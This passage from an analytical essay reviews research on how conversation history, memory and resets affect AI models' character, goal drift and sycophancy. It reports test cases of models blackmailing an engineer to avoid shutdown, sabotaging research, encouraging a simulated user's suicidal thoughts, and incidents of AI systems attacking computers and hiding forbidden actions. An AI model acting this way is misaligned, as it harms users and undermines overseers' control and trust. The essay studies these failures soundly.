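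The effect varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software tools but fell by 0.133 on coding, perhaps because a final program often builds on earlier drafts. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its earlier replies. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the edit turned 51% of the failures into successes and 15% of the successes into failures. Some of the new successes were probably luck, since a second attempt at a failed task sometimes succeeds anyway. The researchers also replaced single replies and repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects. Only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

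In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took real conversations and replaced the assistant's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries. A judge model often rated the resulting answers as highly as those produced with the full replies, or higher. In one conversation, a user received code for one method of analysing data, then asked for a different method. With the earlier reply in its context, the model copied a setting from the first method and introduced a bug. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified 14.3% of 729 GPT-5.2 responses as having this general kind of problem.

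Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the error disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. They take this as evidence that the content of the replies matters more than their length. But this result was almost guaranteed, because a model can't copy a wrong setting or a false fact from text that no longer contains it. Length might still cause other kinds of error.

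The earlier replies in these conversations came from whichever version of ChatGPT the user had been talking to, so GPT-5.2 was picking up errors from text that was only labelled as its own. In one case it apologised for the filler, saying its earlier replies "were unrelated garbage text".

### Drift away from the assistant's character

A model's character, like its accuracy, can change during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, measured this change in three open-weight models. The researchers took each model's average internal state while it answered as an ordinary assistant and subtracted its average state while it played characters such as a ghost or a bard. The difference is a direction called the assistant axis, and the state's position along it shows how assistant-like the model is at any moment.

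The researchers then ran 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with coding or writing, but moved well away from it when the user was in emotional distress or wanted to discuss the nature of AI, so length alone can't be the cause.

The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position. If so, any self-consistency pressure that builds up from reply to reply would have little effect.

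However, the simulated user wrote each message in response to what the model had just said. If a model makes a strange remark about its inner life and the user asks to hear more, this analysis attributes the next strange remark to the user's message. Keeping the user's last message fixed and swapping the model's earlier replies would separate the effect of the message from the effect of those replies.

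The drift can be dangerous. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues could mitigate this by limiting how far the model's state moved along the axis. In tests where users asked two of the models to play harmful characters, the same method reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

The values a model states when playing a character may be steadier. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) simulated societies of characters with assigned values who talked to one another repeatedly. By a strict measure, only 1.9% of GPT-4o's characters drifted from the values they had expressed in their first two conversations. But the societies' overall values still differed from the ones the researchers had assigned, and in the same direction for every model.

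### Agents that take over a drifting task

An agent working on a long task can gradually stop pursuing its assigned goal, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund with a goal such as minimising carbon emissions, then sent them emails and news articles that favoured profit. All four models drifted at least a little, though the best kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. Arike and colleagues link the drift to the models' growing tendency to repeat patterns as the context gets longer.

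In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Despite the pressure, these models pursued a goal of maximising profit for 30 steps with almost no drift. The researchers then gave each model the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and asked it to carry on. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal.

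So the record of earlier actions caused the difference, even though another model had taken those actions. Unclear instructions contributed in some cases. GPT-5-mini returned fully to the goal only when the instructions explicitly required the money already invested to serve that goal too.

When the models inherited a run with a temporary goal, most drifted more if that goal had lasted 32 steps than if it had lasted 16. But the longer record also contained more actions in pursuit of that goal, so the test doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of past behaviour.

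Menon and colleagues also tested models on records of their own actions. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the goal in its standing instructions to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to switch goals. With reasoning, Claude was much better at switching, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably.

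This resembles the everyday idea of someone who carries on because of what she has already done. But the researchers changed the instructions at the top of the conversation without announcing it, and the emails now argued for profit, so a model could reasonably have treated its record as evidence of what it was supposed to be doing. The experiment also didn't compare a model's own record with another model's under the same conditions, so it can't show whether it matters who produced the record.

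The effect also depends on the task. When the agents had to put insured patients first in a hospital queue, most of the newer models recovered from GPT-4o-mini's record.

### What can leave a conversation

A reset removes all of these influences from a model that has only its weights and a new prompt, but many of the products people use carry something over after a reset.

Stored notes are the most familiar exception. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024 with "saved memories", details that users ask it to remember. A second setting lets ChatGPT use information from past chats. In 2026 OpenAI rebuilt the feature to work in the background. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* explains that the system now selects what to keep without being asked, including things it has inferred, and revises its entries over time. For example, it changes a note that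 a user is going to Singapore in July to say that she went.

The current version of ChatGPT can draw on saved memories, past chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI says that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory created from it, and that the summary it shows users may not include everything ChatGPT remembers about them.

The examples in OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* are all facts about the user, such as a name, a favourite colour or a liking for Thai food. A stored profile that Simon Willison published on his blog in 2025 describes the user's programming projects and technical skills. OpenAI says that memory helps ChatGPT learn a user's preferences, projects and constraints. Access to past chats might also give the model its own earlier advice, but that isn't the feature's stated purpose.

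A model that remembers facts about a user can give consistent answers without any pressure to match its earlier ones. Suppose ChatGPT has saved a note that a user opposes a proposed bypass. If it advises against the road in two conversations, it may be agreeing with her each time.

Agents can also write files for themselves. Huang and colleagues describe memory tools that store bug fixes and general constraints for later use. These stored notes are closer to a record of what the agent has done.

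Old answers could also influence a model more slowly, through later training. OpenAI may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has left that setting on, though it excludes business and education customers by default. The old answers would be mixed with many other people's conversations, and the developer might be training the new model to answer differently. Any effect would be more like a change of habit than a memory of having said something.

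### Notes that strengthen a user's opinion

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested agents that decide what to write in their notes. In one of their 1,600 tasks, the user insists that it is never right to throw belongings away and recommends a method called "Sentimental Archiving", which means keeping everything. The researchers then deleted the conversation but kept the agent's notes. When the user asked in a new conversation for a guide to help clients tackle a cluttered room, the agent told the clients to catalogue every item.

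The experiment covered 16 models in two open-source personal agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. Follow-up answers relied on the user's claim 68.1% of the time when the agent had saved it and 35.6% of the time when it had not. Because the agents chose what to save, some of this gap might reflect claims that are easy to accept or models that are easy to sway. But the gap was still 28 points between runs of the same task, and all 32 pairings of model and agent relied on the claim more often after saving it.

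The agent also changed what the user had said when it wrote its notes. In 38.8% of runs, it recorded the claim as a settled preference, fact or procedure, and in 25% it left out where the claim had come from. It could therefore later treat a user's opinion as background knowledge.

Newer models did much better overall. In Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But among the newest models, failures were still more than twice as common after the agent had saved the claim (40.8% compared with 16.8%).

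Firmly telling one model, MiniMax-M3, not to save such claims reduced its failure rate in Hermes-Agent from 35.3% to 29.3%. Before this instruction, the model failed in 30.0% of runs without a saved claim, which implies that it failed in about 53% of runs with one. The instruction reduced the share of runs with a saved claim from 22.8% to 14.2%, which would account for only about 2 of the 6 percentage points. The instruction may also have made the remaining notes more cautious, since fewer of them presented the claim as settled.

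Mao and colleagues didn't test commercial personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, which may keep different notes.

In other experiments, researchers supplied the memories, which avoids the problem of agents choosing what to save. *PersistBench* (2026) put 200 questions to five models with and without stored facts about the user. About 30% of answers were sycophantic without the memories, and substantially more were with them. The judge saw the memories in both cases, so it may have counted as sycophantic some answers that agreed with the user by coincidence.

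*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) controls better for the presence of extra text because it compares biased memories with neutral ones. Agents chose worse settings for their tools in 38% to 83% of cases with biased memories, and in 5% to 12% with neutral ones.

### Notes about the agent's own acts

The notes in those experiments mostly recorded what the user thought, so the experiments are better evidence of lasting sycophancy than of lasting self-consistency pressure. *CaliMem* (2026) describes an example closer to self-consistency pressure. An agent was looking for the best way to process some data, and kept a memory of what it had tried and concluded. It tried rebalancing the data once, got a worse result, and concluded that rebalancing generally didn't work. The result was correct but didn't justify such a general conclusion. Because the agent read that conclusion before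 every later decision, it never tried rebalancing again.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) proposes storing only what the agent did and how it turned out. When the agent needs general advice, it derives that advice from the records and discards it after use. The paper acknowledges that bad advice can still enter the records indirectly, by influencing what the agent does next.

Memory can also preserve a change in an agent's character. *Layered Mutability* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 as agents with a written description of themselves. Editing the description changed their answers a lot, and adding memory changed them only slightly more. But when the experimenters restored the original description and kept the memory, nearly all of the change remained, in meaning as well as wording. Part of this may have come from having any notes in the context, regardless of their content.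 When the experimenters also cleared the memory, no change could remain because the models' input was exactly the same as at the start.

*Elder-Sim* (2026), which simulated elderly people for clinical training, found that persistent memory alone did not materially improve the consistency of their personalities. It recommends relying mainly on fixed traits and beliefs to keep a personality stable, with memory in a secondary role. This fits the studies of people with amnesia.

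### Reading a record and recalling an event

Engineers often call an agent's stored log its "episodic memory", which *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) defines as persistent storage of an agent's experiences across sessions. In the psychological sense of the term, a stored record isn't enough, since someone with severe amnesia could read in her diary that she signed a petition and still not remember signing it.

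A record can influence people, as the reminders did in Salti and colleagues' holiday experiment. A note of a model's own past advice might also influence the model, although Chen and colleagues found that models were more likely to challenge a claim when it appeared as a memory.

The model is also in a worse position than most people to notice that a record is wrong. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that stored knowledge can drift from the truth as a system repeatedly summarises it. For example, "The assistant advised against the bypass until the traffic figures are in" could shrink to "The assistant opposes the bypass". A resident who read that about herself might remember that she had only wanted to wait for the figures, but a model that had only the note could not know it had been less certain.

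## Whether resetting conversations helps or hinders stable character

Developers can decide how much of its past a model reads. They can start every conversation with no history, give the model old transcripts, or store a few notes. Whether a reset helps depends on whether the model's earlier answers tend to make its later behavior worse or better.

### Five questions at a time

Microsoft began resetting conversations in February 2023, after some had gone badly wrong in a newly opened preview of the chatbot in its Bing search engine. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the chatbot told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that he and his wife didn't love each other.

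Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit on Bing chat of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model, and that clearing the context would prevent this. According to Reuters' *Microsoft limits Bing chats to 5 questions per session*, the decision came days after media reports that some of the chatbot's answers were potentially dangerous.

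The limit probably made little difference to most users. According to Microsoft's data, the vast majority found what they wanted within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The company soon raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day.

This is fairly weak evidence that resets work. The notice includes no figures on how the chatbot behaved before and after the change. A short session also gives a user less time to coax a chatbot into saying something strange, so the model's own earlier replies may have contributed little to the problem.

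OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. For example, the model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. This supports keeping conversations shorter, but again doesn't show whether the cause is the model's earlier replies, the user's messages or the conversation's length. When Li and colleagues replaced only the model's replies, they reversed just a small part of the decline seen in long conversations.

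### What a reset saves and what it loses

Suppose each reply has a 1% chance of tipping a conversation into a bad state that lasts until the conversation ends. In one conversation of 50 replies, about 11 will be bad on average. If the same 50 replies are split into ten conversations of five, about 1.5 will be. But the chance of at least one bad reply is about 40% either way.

In this example, resets stop the first slip from becoming a precedent, but they don't prevent the slip itself. Resets therefore help a lot when harm builds up over many replies, as it might for an increasingly distressed user, but much less when a single act does the damage, such as an agent sending confidential files to a stranger.

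Resets remove good precedents too, as in the earlier example of careful and reckless speakers. They also remove the user's corrections. A user who has explained that the traffic figures are in thousands will have to explain it again, and the model may repeat its mistake before she does.

A system with memory can preserve a bad conclusion as easily as a good one, so remembering everything isn't obviously better. The data-processing agent that tried rebalancing once and never tried it again would have benefited from forgetting the first attempt. Whether memory helps on average depends on how good the first answers were and how easily later evidence can change them, both of which vary by task.

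### Tasks that end

The engineer Eric Drexler argues more broadly for limits in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He says that very capable AI doesn't have to be a single agent pursuing long-term goals. People could instead use a wide range of AI services, each performing a task with limited time and resources. A service might design a bridge or translate a book, deliver the result, and stop.

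A system that starts each task without the text of earlier ones can't build up a plan over months or come to treat an old assignment as its own cause. Resets also make testing easier, because developers can run thousands of new conversations before release and see roughly what users will see. A system that accumulates memories may end up in a state that no tester examined.

But Drexler's limits apply to the whole task, while a reset limits only the text the model can read. An agent might work on one task for days without a reset, long enough to drift, and the files it produces may then become the starting point for the next task. Training could also leave a model with an aim that it pursues in every conversation without remembering the others. Separate copies would then work toward the same aim without communicating, because they have the same weights.

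### Answering for earlier advice

The case against resets starts with the objection in *Irresponsible Counselors* that a model has no commitment to correcting its earlier harmful advice. A company can still take responsibility by keeping a log of the advice, paying compensation and changing its product, but the log doesn't change how the model acts in its next conversation.

A user could try to hold a model to an earlier answer by pasting it into a new conversation. A resident whose neighbour says she signed a petition may remember that she didn't, but a model with no record of its own can't check the user's claim, so the user could invent a promise. People could rely on a model's commitments only if the software supplied each new conversation with a record that neither the user nor the model could rewrite.

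Resetting conversations also makes it harder for a model to learn from its mistakes. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it wants Claude to take ownership of its mistakes and to "try to learn and grow in response", as an ethically mature adult would. Claude can do some of this within a conversation by admitting and correcting an error, but after a reset it has no record of the error to learn from.

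The company can instead find the failure and train the next version to behave differently. This is slower than a person learning through remorse, and the company will never hear about many failures. But unlike when an agent writes its own lessons, somebody can check the lesson before the model learns it, and the correction reaches every copy of the model.

Anthropic hopes Claude's core identity will stay the same across very different conversations, partly because it expects stability to make behaviour more predictable and to go along with good traits in general. It doesn't present memory as a requirement for good character. It lists losing memory at the end of a conversation among the facts Claude might find distressing, and encourages Claude to think about them without assuming it must react as a human would.

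The constitution also suggests that a lasting commitment to safety and ethics may depend partly on Claude's own choice, as well as on what Claude is already like. A person can remember making such a choice. A model without memory would have to make it again in every conversation, and the result would depend on its weights and the new context. The amnesic patients who kept their characters suggest that this could work, but only if the underlying dispositions are good.

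### What a new conversation starts from

A reset restores whatever dispositions training left in the model, including any bad ones. Suppose the model starts 2% of new conversations in a harmful character and stays in it until the end. Over ten separate conversations, there is an 18% chance that at least one will be harmful. If memory carried the first conversation's character into the other nine, there would be a 2% chance that all ten would be harmful and a 98% chance that none would. The expected number of harmful conversations is 0.2 in both cases, but resets make it more likely that at least one occurs, so they are worse where a single harmful conversation could be disastrous.

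Anthropic has seen models misbehave when they had no earlier misbehavior to stay consistent with. In tests published in 2025, models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas as office agents, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this behavior in Claude 4 models mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools, so when the model acted as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from general text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs.

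In a test that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Its safety training seems to have been tied partly to the character named Claude. Resetting the conversation can't correct this, because the next scenario may also use a different name.

### Teaching reasons instead of keeping a record

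If training can give a model good character, the model may not need to remember its past good behavior. Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways to train for good character, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three fictional scenarios that gave it a reason to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour rate |
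|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the assistant also discusses its values and reasons | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

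In the second row, the rate changed surprisingly little, even though every example showed an assistant doing the right thing in a situation very like the tests. Adding the reasons had a much larger effect.

The advice examples are more relevant to the argument about remembered acts. In these, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only helps her think it through, so the model never practises resisting temptation itself. After training on these examples, it still did as well on the tests as it did after training on 28 times as much text about situations like those in the tests. At least in these tests, then, a model can learn to behave better without a record of its own good behaviour.

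It is less clear why the advice was so effective. In the final rewrite, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and revised it to match more closely, which may have improved the reasoning, conclusions and tone all at once. Kutasov and colleagues are also referring to the reasons the assistant gives the user, since the training examples contained no private reasoning. A model could learn to give good reasons without those reasons guiding its behaviour.

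Training on both documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave admirably reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvements from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is encouraging for the stability of a model's character.

### Character that stays in one setting

A low misbehaviour score on a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if the developer trained the model on similar tests. When Kutasov and colleagues trained on imitations of the blackmail scenario, misbehaviour fell in that scenario but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those imitations.

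The better methods may have limits too. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies how its models work internally, Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

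Lindsey's remark is a general judgement without figures, whereas Kutasov and colleagues report controlled experiments. But the remark is seven months more recent, and the experiments used older models and mostly fictional tests. I'd give the remark considerable weight, particularly since Anthropic has good reason to want its character training to work.

It is also hard to reconcile with the claim in Anthropic's constitution that training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of who it is. The constitution gives the example of a rule to recommend professional help whenever emotional topics come up, from which Claude might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Both claims could be true, because an unintended lesson might spread widely while the intended one does not. That would be the worst combination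 for anyone relying on resets, since each new conversation would bring back the side effects of training but not always the intended character.

### Rewarding agreement between separate conversations

Developers could also train directly for consistency. Ordinary training scores each answer by itself, so a model can give two answers that each look fine but contradict each other. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should score groups of answers together.

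In the simplest version, the model answers two related questions, *x*₁ and *x*₂, with *y*₁ and *y*₂. A function φ(*x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂) equals 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they don't. Training maximises the usual score plus λ times the average of φ, where λ sets how much consistency counts. Training meant to reduce sycophancy might take *x*₁ from a user who favours the bypass and *x*₂ from one who opposes it, with φ equal to −1 if the model's two recommendations differ.

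This kind of consistency survives a reset because it is in the weights. A model's answers in two conversations can agree even if it has no record of one when it gives the other. This consistency therefore substitutes fairly directly for the stabiliser that models are supposed to lack.

A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. In the earlier bypass example, the model that answered no 98% of the time was far more consistent between conversations than the one that answered no 55% of the time, but a model that answered no only 2% of the time would be just as consistent. Rewarding agreement alone would push the 55% model towards no, only because it started out answering no slightly more than half the time. Salamon and Rayhawk worry that people get stuck in much the same way.

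Pres and colleagues want to combine the consistency score with ordinary training, partly to rule out trivial solutions. That works well for arithmetic, where the ordinary score can favour the right answer. It helps less with a question like the bypass, on which reasonable people disagree and the ordinary score may not favour either side.

They also acknowledge that consistency training has amplified sycophancy in models that researchers built to study it. A poor choice of pairs could cause this. If both versions of a question come from a user who favours the road and only the wording differs, a model that always agrees with the user gets a perfect score.

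They also propose training a model so that its descriptions of its own behaviour match what it does, which comes closer to keeping one's word. If a model says it would refuse a request but then complies, developers can train it to change either the description or the behaviour. In Festinger's theory a person faces much the same choice, but here the developer makes it. Training the behaviour would make the model do what it says it would do, which is desirable only if the behaviour it describes is good.

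### Loyalty to an assigned identity

The standing instructions at the start of a new conversation can tell the model what it is. *The Artificial Self* (2026) reports an experiment in which models received one description of their identity, such as one that identified them with their weights or their character, and then rated how much they would like to switch to others. They gave very low ratings to a description that contradicted itself. The paper suggests that a model predicts text partly by modelling whatever produces it, and that a coherent identity makes this easier.

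A follow-up experiment tested how models rate a contradictory identity that they already have. It added contradictions to six identities and tested five models in 4,200 trials. On average, the models rated every coherent identity above its contradictory counterpart. But when a model's own instructions contained a contradictory identity, that identity received the highest average rating in 36 of 48 arrangements and the second-highest in the other 12.

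GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 accounted for much of this because they preferred their assigned identity every time. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so less often. Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions but sometimes excused them. In one trial it decided that the contradictions felt productive because they reflected real uncertainty. The follow-up found no case in which it was as generous to a contradictory identity it had not been assigned.

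This resembles a person defending a choice she believes she made, except that the models had only read a description and hadn't chosen or done anything. Some of them treated the matching option as the natural one because it involved no change. The ratings also don't show whether a model would act on its assigned identity or keep it over a long conversation.

The result still matters for resets, because a model that readily takes the side of whatever identity its instructions give it will start each conversation as whichever character those instructions describe, which may not be the same one each time. A company that writes careful instructions can use this to keep the character stable. That is harder if other developers or users can also write instructions, because then only training limits which characters the model will accept.

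### Memory with limits

Developers could store a short list of commitments from a conversation, each with its date, source and conditions, and discard the rest of the transcript, including the user's distress, the model's odd remarks and any string of errors. A note such as "On 3 March the assistant advised waiting for the traffic figures" would let the model account for its earlier advice in the next conversation without implying that the model opposes the bypass.

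Users who can see and edit the list should catch some mistakes. A user who reads "The assistant opposes the bypass" can restore the missing condition. But she is less likely to object to a note that records her own opinion as fact, a common fault in the notes Mao and colleagues studied. She could also delete advice she didn't like. So visible memory probably protects better against errors about the user than against sycophancy. A record meant to keep the model consistent with its earlier advice would need some entries that the user can read but not change.

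Returning an old answer as the assistant's own message may put more pressure on the model to repeat it than returning the same answer as a labelled memory, which models seem more likely to question. The labelled memory seems better for most purposes, because the model can consider its earlier advice and still reject it. To undo a change in character, developers have to clear the model's notes as well as restore its original instructions, since the agents in *Layered Mutability* kept nearly all of the change when their notes survived.

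An experiment could compare these designs. Researchers would let a model give advice in one conversation, then randomly assign the next conversation to start with nothing, the full transcript, a note of the advice, or a note of the advice and the reasons for it. In half of the new conversations, the user would present good evidence against the advice. In the other half, the user would only insist that it was wrong. A design that helps should make the model change its advice more often in response to evidence than in response to insistence. Researchers would need to compare both rates, because if they counted only how often the model repeated its advice, a model that ignored good evidence would score well.
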